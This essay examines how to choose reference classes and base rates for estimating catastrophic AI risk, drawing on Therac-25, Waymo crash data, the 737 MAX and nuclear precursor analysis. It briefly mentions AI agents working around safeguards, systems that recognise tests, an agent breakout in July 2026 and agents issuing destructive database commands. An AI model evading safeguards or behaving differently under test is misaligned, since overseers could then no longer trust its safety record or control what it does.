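To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster chooses a reference class, counts how often its members went badly, and adjusts for how the new case differs. With AI, choosing the class causes most of the difficulty, because AI belongs to many classes and their rates differ enormously.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that everything belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a man of 50 will live to 60. He is English, he smokes, he runs marathons, and his father died at 45. Death rates for English people, smokers and runners all differ, and only he fits the full description. A narrower class resembles him more closely but has fewer members, so its rate is less certain.

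Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as frequency also face the problem of choosing a comparison class. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief does not have to count cases, but if known frequencies are supposed to guide that belief, they still have to decide which frequencies to use.

The problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025). An insurer with a million customers can check its forecasts among smokers, among runners and among people who are both, and correct them wherever they are off. But statistics alone can't settle an individual case, as the paper acknowledges, and the arrival of AI far more capable than people would be one.

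### The outside view

Forecasters use reference classes despite this problem because forecasts based only on the details of the case tend to be worse. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools, and its members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked one of them, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

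Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat their problem as unique and take an inside view, which starts from plans and scenarios. They thought an outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out, was much more likely to give a realistic estimate if both methods were applied with equal skill.

Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the textbook comparison was a fluke and should not count as evidence for the outside view. He claimed that an outside view gives roughly the right range if the reference class is "properly chosen". A forecaster can then adjust the estimate, as one would raise a guess about a woman's height on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

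A company's plan for keeping its models under control and a detailed story of how an AI takes over are both inside views. Each step added to the story makes it more vivid but less probable. The outside view is therefore a check on both optimists and pessimists, provided they can agree on a comparison class.

### What AI might be a case of

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) was an early attempt to collect reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. In the table below, the first row is a rough figure for modern airlines, the second comes from the Therac-25 accidents, and the last four use Freitas-Groff's figures.

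| AI as a case of | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An automated airliner | Fatal accident, per flight | Well below 1 in a million |
| A computer-controlled medical device | Therac-25 machines that overdosed someone | 4 in 11 |
| A new drug | Withdrawal from the US market over safety | 1.4 per cent |
| A car model | Recall involving a risk of death | 8 per cent |
| An invention people might have feared | Human extinction | 0 in about 81 |
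| A newly dominant species | Large animal species lost after humans arrived | 50 per cent |

These rates differ partly because they are measured over different units. A flight lasts hours, while a car model stays on the road for decades. If each use of AI counts as a trial, as each flight does, an accident rate of one in a million would mean a thousand accidents for every billion uses. AI could also be treated as a single invention, which would make it only one trial.

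The outcomes differ too. A recall is usually a nuisance, so the 8 per cent figure is not a probability of catastrophe. Freitas-Groff treats recall rates as an upper bound on the rate of defects that could cause extinction, though he gives some weight to the view that any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic.

The Therac-25 row was also selected on the outcome. A fair rate for medical devices would be calculated from every computer-controlled machine that hospitals bought in the same years.

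### From one in ten thousand to one in six

Freitas-Groff estimates the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the comparison classes. He calls the exercise rough and does not recommend treating its results as final.

His fifty-year figures, averaged within each class, are 6.7 per cent for newly dominant species, 3.9 per cent for past inventions, 2.3 per cent for product defects, 0.07 per cent for AI systems so far, and 0.005 per cent for known extinction threats such as asteroids and biological weapons. He gives the most weight to newly dominant species, then to the known threats, and much less to the others.

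He finds past harm from AI systems, the comparison class closest to automation accidents, uninformative about extinction. At the time, AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen recorded incidents. To extrapolate from those incidents to eight billion deaths, he had to assume a distribution of death tolls. The yearly probability was practically zero with a normal distribution and up to about 1 in 10,000 with a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous events. None of the distributions fitted the data well enough to pass a statistical test.

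The choice of class matters just as much within the species category. About half of large animal species died out after humans reached their part of the world. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average great ape species accounts for only 6.25 per cent. Averaging over all primates, of which there are about 450 species, lowers the figure to 0.11 per cent.

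Each of these figures can be defended. Anyone who uses the human figure alone has chosen the species because of what it did, which is selection on the outcome. But an average over all primates includes species such as lemurs, which are poor evidence of how a much more intelligent newcomer affects its neighbours. The human figure is more relevant if crossing some threshold of general intelligence is what matters, and the averages are more relevant if being cleverer than other animals usually makes little difference to them. We can't tell from the extinction counts which is true, because only one species has crossed such a threshold.

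The way of averaging across classes matters even more than the weights might suggest. Freitas-Groff's overall fifty-year estimate is 3.75 per cent with an arithmetic mean and 0.03 per cent with a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The arithmetic mean seems right for someone who thinks one of the classes gives the true rate but does not know which. With equal confidence in the species figure and the figure for known threats, the probability is

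0.5 × 6.7 per cent + 0.5 × 0.005 per cent ≈ 3.4 per cent.

The geometric mean of the same two figures is about 0.2 per cent. With the arithmetic mean, sceptics can get below 0.1 per cent only by giving the species figure a weight of less than about 1.5 per cent, however low the other rates are. People who expect doom are constrained too, because only the class of large animals that met humans gives a probability near 50 per cent or higher.

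Critics call this method reference class tennis because each side picks the class that favours its view and the disagreement remains unresolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also complained that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a given number. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to find disagreements, but it does not make the 3.75 per cent a measurement.

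He also considered outcomes other than extinction. He estimated that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to people, a far larger effect than the extinction figures imply. Such control need not be harmful if people decide how the AI uses those resources.

### No extinctions in 81 inventions

The argument that people have feared many inventions and survived them all can be quantified. Freitas-Groff selected inventions from a historical timeline for which he could construct a story of near-extinction. His published results imply that he counted 81 inventions for the fifty-year estimate and 91 for the ten-year estimate, presumably because some are too recent for the longer period.

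None of the 81 killed everyone, but a rate of exactly zero would be too confident a conclusion. A common remedy is to start from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before any data arrive. With a Beta(a, b) prior and k events in n trials, the average estimate of the rate becomes

(k + a) / (n + a + b).

Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1. With k = 0 and n = 81, the estimated rate is 0.5/82, or 0.61 per cent. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is also reasonable. It treats all rates as equally plausible and gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent, which is about twice as high.

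How the inventions are counted matters more. Freitas-Groff also grouped them into about nine categories, for which the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives 5 per cent and the uniform prior gives 9 per cent. Whether ten kinds of explosive count as ten trials or one depends on how independent their dangers were, and there is no formula for judging that.

One can also ask which rates the record rules out. If each invention had carried a 5.5 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all 81 would have been

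(1 − 0.055)⁸¹ ≈ 1 per cent.

So the record is strong evidence against rates much above 5.5 per cent and weak evidence against rates of 1 or 2 per cent. With nine trials, even a rate of 40 per cent would leave a 1 per cent chance of so clean a record. (Zero is also the only count that living people could have observed, although critics of the anthropic shadow deny that this spoils the inference.)

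All of this assumes that the inventions resemble AI in how they might kill. If only ten of the 81 could have ended humanity, the other 71 don't count as trials, and the estimate rises to 4.5 per cent. Freitas-Groff expects his figures for this class to be too high, since the calculation ignores everything else people know, such as how hard it is to kill every human being. Humanity's survival of past inventions makes near-certain doom hard to defend, but it can't bring the estimate down to one in a million.

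### Catastrophes since 1500

Another comparison class is disasters of any kind. An AI researcher who tallied wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters found eleven since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent a year. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to severity, so a disaster killing 10 per cent of humanity would have a chance of about 0.2 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over 25 years.

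The eleven events that killed 1 per cent of humanity were all epidemics, wars or famines. Technological disasters killed far fewer people, so a forecaster who used "accidents with technology" as the reference class would start from a count of zero. One who used "events that kill 1 per cent of humanity" would start from eleven, but would still have to work out how many of them AI could cause or make worse.

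The researcher argued that base rates help to identify which differences between past and present matter, in reply to the objection that the two are too different for such rates to be informative. Many inventions have appeared without causing a catastrophe of this size, so the fact that AI is a technology should not raise anyone's estimate much. It is more informative to ask whether AI shares features with things that have caused catastrophes. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies do harm by coordinating. AI can do both, and it adapts quickly. On this basis he expected AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent risk over 25 years.

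The reply gives a reason to move AI out of the class of ordinary inventions, but the size of the adjustment is his own judgement. An argument by analogy also needs more than a shared feature. A virus, for example, has no owner who can switch it off, and people disagree about whether AI differs in this respect.

A rate per year also has a problem, because it treats every year as equal exposure. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes depend on economic or technological change rather than time, recent decades should have had far more of them than earlier ones. The researcher did not see this in the data, but any trend is hard to read because older disasters are less likely to appear in the record. Whether exposure is measured by years or by change matters greatly for AI, since if change is as fast as some forecast, a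 few years would contain centuries of exposure.

### How little a clean record proves

As the 500 safe patients at Tyler showed, a clean record says very little about rare faults. The 95 per cent upper limit on a failure rate comes from setting the chance of n uses without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent and solving for a small p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

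*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explains what this means for safety. Aviation rules aimed to keep catastrophic failures of critical systems below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need 340 years, and any change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

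They also gave a simple formula for what to expect next. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, in the sense of treating all rates as equally plausible. The probability that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

If an observer has no other grounds for confidence, a year without failure implies only a 50 per cent chance of a second such year and a 10 per cent chance of nine more. Other grounds, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, can justify better odds, but the extra confidence then comes from those grounds and not from the year of operation. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds could support a figure of one in a billion either.

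AECL had no such grounds for the probabilities in its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25. *Medical Devices* reports that the analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. The analysis justified neither number. Because it left out programming errors, the figures at best covered faults in the computer's hardware.

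AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, and then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had passed without a dangerous error, the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one error per 900 hours. If 10⁻¹¹ is a rate per hour, it is about 100 million times lower than that. The tens of thousands of treatments before the first overdose were better evidence, but they could not support a rate below about one in ten thousand treatments.

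The same kind of arithmetic may explain the claim that the microswitch repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer. *Medical Devices* suggests that someone may have multiplied the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about 10⁻⁵, by those of the other safeguards. Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but one program controlled several of them. AECL then used the result as evidence that its machine could not have burned the first patient at Yakima, and did not investigate.

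Very small calculated probabilities are unreliable because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an analysis has missed an important cause of failure, and that the missed cause would produce an overdose once in 10,000 treatments. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the risk per treatment, 10,000 times the 10⁻¹¹ that AECL assigned. Any estimate that puts the risk from an AI system at one in a billion should likewise account for the chance that the analysis left something out.

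None of this is evidence of danger, so someone who starts with a low estimate for good reasons may keep it.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best case for comparing a famous AI accident with a base rate, because at least one company publishes how far its cars have driven. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

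Uber's test cars had driven about 3 million miles when one of them killed someone. That is nearly 30 times the rate for American drivers, who have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. But a rate based on one event is very imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate, to 190. People also calculated Uber's rate because someone had died, which biases it upwards. The death was therefore poor evidence about how dangerous driverless cars would be, though it was good evidence about what had gone wrong at Uber.

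Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) follows from those two rates.

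The number of serious crashes behind these rates is small. In its previous update, which covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. Allowing only for chance variation in these counts, the reduction is between roughly 83 and 99 per cent, so the advantage is clear but its exact size is uncertain. Crashes with any reported injury were much more numerous, at 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 3.91 for human drivers.

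Deaths are harder to compare precisely, because human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the average American rate.

The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo can't adjust it for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also doesn't correct the serious-injury benchmark for crashes not reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A benchmark of only alert drivers would be harder to beat, but Waymo notes that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

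The comparison also applies only to certain roads. The benchmark excludes motorways, and the cities have no significant snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, looked at crashes serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin.

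The Austin figure rests on about 555,000 driverless miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result substantially. An Austin newspaper could truthfully have reported that driverless cars were no safer than people, while a Phoenix newspaper could have reported that they were safer.

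The study also shows how much safety comparisons depend on companies publishing their mileage. The researchers judged 159 incidents to be police-reportable or potentially so, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox. Ranking the companies by number of crashes would have made Waymo look worst, but only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a direct comparison.

A forecaster who concluded from the Tempe crash that driverless cars would be more dangerous than human drivers would have been wrong about Waymo. Concluding from Waymo's record that AI agents will be safe would be a similar mistake, because driving is one task with a human benchmark, and most crashes harm only a few people. Waymo's software has also changed, so its older miles should count for less, and its 271 million miles don't measure the risk that one faulty update or a hacker disables the whole fleet at once.

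### What forecasters do with base rates

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent.

The institute then brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics' final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. Weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The sceptics tended to start from how rarely anything so extreme happens and how slowly the world usually changes, and wanted strong evidence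 before moving far from that starting point. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous from the outset.

Both groups were therefore reasoning from a comparison class. The sceptics' starting point resembles Freitas-Groff's class of known extinction threats, with a base rate of 0.005 per cent, and the concerned group's resembles his class of newly dominant species, with a base rate of 6.7 per cent. More skill in handling base rates would not have resolved their disagreement, because it was about which rate to use.

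In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's review of the tournament that year found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Extrapolating from the usual pace of technological change had made their forecasts too low.

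This is evidence against forecasts of risk that depend on slow progress, but it matters less for the rest of the estimate. Suppose a sceptic's 0.12 per cent came from a 30 per cent chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 and a 0.4 per cent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent triples the result to 0.36 per cent, still far below 20 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the second figure. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

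## Combining accident cases with base rates

An accident case can show why something went wrong, but a base rate is needed to show how often such things happen. The crash of Air France 447 showed how a brief loss of airspeed readings could end in a stall, while the records of other flights showed how often airspeed probes iced up. Anyone applying either finding to a new type of aircraft would also have to judge how closely its probes, displays and pilots resembled the old ones.

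Cases can also help in choosing the base rate. The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25, but independent circuits made it harmless. A hospital buying a Therac-25 in 1987 should therefore have looked at the record of machines without such circuits rather than that of all accelerators.

People usually judge similarity informally, so they can easily give an old accident whatever weight suits their argument. Medical statisticians have a method for making this judgement explicit.

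### Counting an old case as part of a new one

Medical researchers often have plenty of data from an old trial and only a little from a new one. If they pool the two, differences between the patients or hospitals may mislead them, but if they ignore the old trial they waste information. In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a compromise called the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

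prior for θ ∝ L(θ | old data)ᵃ × π₀(θ).

Here θ is the unknown failure rate, L is the probability of the old data at that rate, and π₀ is what the researchers believed about θ before seeing any data. Setting a = 0 discards the old data, and setting a = 1 gives each old observation the same weight as a new one.

With simple counts of failures, each old observation counts as a fraction a of a new one. Suppose k of n new systems failed and k₀ of n₀ old ones did. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions, the estimated failure rate is

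(k + a·k₀ + 0.5) / (n + a·n₀ + 1).

In the invented example below, 2 of 200 older systems failed, and so did 1 of 10 new ones.

| Fraction a | The 200 old systems count as | Estimated failure rate of the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 new systems | 13.6 per cent |
| 0.1 | 20 new systems | 5.5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 100 new systems | 2.3 per cent |
| 1 | 200 new systems | 1.7 per cent |

The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, even though both use the same data. Anyone who thinks the rate is below 5 per cent has to set a to at least 0.12, which means counting the 200 old systems as at least 24 new ones. People can then debate whether that weighting is reasonable.

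### Who chooses the fraction

Researchers running a clinical trial can fix *a* before they see the results, or try several values and report how much the answer changes, but someone choosing *a* in an argument about AI usually knows which value would help their case.

Statisticians can treat a, the weight given to old data from 0 (none) to 1 (full), as unknown and estimate it, but the data do not reliably settle its value. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reports that the method discounts old data even when they do not conflict with new data. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved for a common family of models that the estimate goes to 0 if there is any discrepancy, yet does not go to 1 when the data match perfectly.

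A few new observations hardly help to show whether older data are a good guide. In the example, the chance of seeing exactly one failure in ten new systems is between about 9 and 21 per cent for every possible value of a, so ten systems are too few to judge the older 200.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the value of a that gives the best predictions. For a single failure rate it is

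a = 1 / (2n₀D + 1),

where D measures how far the old rate p₀ is from the new rate p:

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p)].

If the true rates are 1 per cent for old systems and 10 per cent for new ones, D is about 0.071 and the best a is about 0.03. The 200 old systems should then count as about seven new ones. More old data would barely help, because the old systems can never count as more than 1/(2D) new ones, which is also about seven. A million old systems would be worth no more than that. If the new rate is only 2 per cent, the 200 old systems should count as about 89. (The formula is an approximation that works best when there are many new observations, so these figures are rough.)

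This limit matters for AI because older automation has a long record, and even billions of safe flights can't make up for a large difference between autopilots and AI agents.

The formula is circular in practice, because it requires the new failure rate, which is what people want to find out. Reznik points out that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is enough, because doubling the best a makes predictions only slightly worse. That is more helpful for drug trials than for AI catastrophes, where the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project differed by a factor of more than 100.

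The choice of a therefore has to rest on what people know about the two systems, and it should depend on the question. Someone estimating how often tired operators miss an alarm could use a high value of a for older accidents, because the operators are human in both cases. Someone estimating how often a safeguard holds should use a much lower value, because an AI agent, unlike a radiation machine, may look for ways around the safeguard. The value can also differ between sources. *ANPP* (2024) describes methods that give each historical data set its own discount and let the discounts depend on one another. These methods would suit aviation and medical records, because if one is a poor guide to AI, the other probably is too.

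*The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that the old and new data also have to measure the same outcome. Changing the value of *a* cannot convert a rate of plane crashes into a rate of deleted databases.

Whoever chooses the weight a should write down its value and the reasons for it before doing the calculation, and should apply the same weight to safe records and accidents. Someone who counts each safe flight as a hundredth of an observation because AI is so different from aviation can't then count the 737 MAX crashes in full.

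### When the old cases may not apply at all

The power prior treats every old case as somewhat informative. Sometimes the doubt is of another kind, because the old class may describe the new system well or may be entirely irrelevant to it. If r is the probability that the old class applies, then

total risk = r × old rate + (1 − r) × rate if the old class does not apply.

Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that an AI system belongs with older automation, which has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and thinks the rate would be 10 per cent otherwise. The total is

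0.8 × 0.1 per cent + 0.2 × 10 per cent ≈ 2.1 per cent.

About 96 per cent of this risk comes from the second term. Even if the older systems had never failed, the total would still be 2 per cent, so a longer safe record for them would be almost useless. Finding out whether the old class applies would help much more.

Experience with the new system can show this. One method that *From priors to performance* (2026) compares is a mixture of an informative prior and a vague one, in which new data change the weight of each. In the example, if 20 of the new systems run without a failure, r rises from 0.8 to 0.97 and the risk for the next one falls to 0.4 per cent. If the very first one fails, r drops to about 0.04 and the risk rises to 9.6 per cent. A single accident can therefore matter a great deal when it happens to a system of the new kind. (The 20 successes count only if a failure would have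 shown itself, which is doubtful for a system that recognises tests.)

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to arguments that a risk is tiny, such as the one behind AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹, with r as the probability that the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. The real chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

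Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a hidden flaw in an argument will usually raise a tiny risk estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. They add that the reverse is true of extremely high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, but has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about 80 per cent.

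A more serious objection is that the alternative rate is a guess, and different guesses can lead to very different conclusions. Ord and colleagues concede that this rate is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. In the first example, changing the rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the total to about 0.3 per cent, while changing it to 50 per cent raises the total to about 10 per cent.

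*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large trials to rely on either, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to act on a guess when a decision can't wait, but the total is still as uncertain as the guess. The total should be given as a range, with the alternative rate stated so that others can substitute their own.

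### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

Some industries can estimate accident probabilities, rather than guess them, from events in which nobody was hurt. They study precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to an accident without causing the full harm. A near miss is one kind of precursor. In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

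NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts have a risk model of each plant, which maps the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core. They enter whatever failed in the real event and leave everything else at its usual probability of failure. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to do its job. The model then gives the probability that the event would have damaged the core. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

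On 24 July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside electricity supply. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup water pumps started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance of core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. The real model includes many more combinations of failures, but a simple example with invented figures shows how such a number can arise. If damage required two generators to fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and the crew to fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 25, the probability of damage would also be 1 in 250,000.

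The scores matter more than the number of events. The NRC recorded 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, including cracked nozzles and a degraded reactor vessel head, scored 6 × 10⁻³. That is 1,500 times the South Texas figure, but a plain list of incidents would count each event once.

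Counts also depend on the threshold. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the event at South Texas, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor because the threshold for events that shut a reactor down varies from plant to plant.

The programme largely avoids selection on the outcome because it starts from reports that plants must file whether or not serious harm resulted. In 2024 there were 165 reports. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, and nine of those were precursors. They found a tenth precursor through an inspection. However, most of the programme's models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. Plants also don't usually have to report the failure of one part of a system that has backups.

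### The estimate of further 737 MAX crashes

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, made a similar calculation with much weaker inputs after the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air flight in October 2018. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover if the plane wrongly pushed its nose down. On 3 December it estimated what would happen if pilots had these instructions but Boeing never corrected MCAS, the software responsible.

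The FAA's risk assessment of the 737 MAX estimated 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 planes and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives the period as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45.

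The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction expected by July 2019. The second crash happened on 10 March, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

The estimated risk over the next few months was much smaller than the total of 15 predicted crashes suggests, which makes the decision to keep flying easier to defend. If 4,800 planes each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to about one per 9,400 plane-years. Only a few hundred planes were in service, so the estimate implied a roughly 2 per cent chance of another crash before July. Whether 2 per cent was acceptable is debatable, and the FAA's own rules required some action whenever the predicted number of crashes exceeded 0.02.

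The larger problem was the FAA's estimate of how many crews would fail to respond. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March was about 1 per cent. If half of all crews would have failed to respond, and the crash rate rose in proportion, the chance was about 37 per cent. The second crash was therefore about 40 times as likely on the more pessimistic assumption, which made it strong evidence that the FAA had trusted pilots too much.

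This criticism rests partly on evidence from before the crashes. The House Transportation Committee notes that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. It also criticises Boeing for withholding important data about pilots' reactions from the FAA.

Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose such a figure for a different analysis by asking several pilots, getting wildly different answers and settling on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the method's handbook gave no guidance on uncertainty and that the method had no proper way to assess crew reliability. The FAA refused to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with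 the reviewers.

An estimate based on a single accident can look as exact as one from the NRC's models, even though it depends mostly on a single guess. It would have been better to publish a range, such as the number of crashes expected if one crew in 100, one in ten or one in two failed to respond.

### What these methods need that AI lacks

Both methods require a list of the steps between a fault and a disaster, a failure probability for each step, and a count of exposure. The system also has to stay much the same while people collect the data.

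For catastrophic AI risk, analysts don't even have a list of what could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that people mostly know what could go wrong in medicine or climate science, whereas many possible harms from AI have never happened and no one has thought of them. To score the July 2026 breakout by OpenAI's agents as a precursor to catastrophe, analysts would have to know which further safeguards stood in the way and how often each would stop such agents, but people do not agree on what steps remained between the breakout and a catastrophe.

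Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate their probability and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers estimate the losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Separating the groups is sensible because people who invent a vivid scenario may overestimate its probability. But the proposal is supported by a mathematical model rather than a trial, and underwriters with no past losses to consult would still be guessing.

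This approach is more promising for narrower harms. A company that gives a coding agent access to its customer database could measure how often the agent issues a destructive command, how often the permission system blocks it, and how often backups restore the data. Srivastava and Sah show that, under certain assumptions, the chance that a failure leads to harm equals the chance that the system carries out its faulty output. Engineers can lower that chance, for example by making the system quicker to stop. The formula is useful once someone has measured the numbers, but Srivastava and Sah only assumed them when they estimated that better oversight would have cut Knight Capital's expected loss by 83 per cent, by lowering this chance from 0.9 to 0.15.

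### Scoring the details of one case

An accident may have a detailed history even if no risk model exists for it. Researchers can assign a likelihood ratio to each detail using a Bayesian version of process tracing, the method that George and Bennett defend. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, have explained how to do this. The researcher states rival explanations that can't both be true, assumes each in turn, and asks how surprising each piece of evidence would then be.

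Two possible explanations of AECL's behaviour before the Tyler overdoses are that the company dismissed reports of harm, or that it investigated in good faith and the fault was too hard to find. The probabilities below are invented.

| What AECL did | Probability if it dismissed reports | Probability if it acted in good faith | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed a microswitch without reproducing the failure | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
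| Told the Yakima hospital that there had been no other incidents | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Did not install an independent check after three requests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 48, which would raise the probability that AECL dismissed reports from 50 to 98 per cent. Fairfield and Charman express such ratios in decibels, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm, so that researchers can add them and compare them with the loudness of sounds. A ratio of 48 is about 17 decibels.

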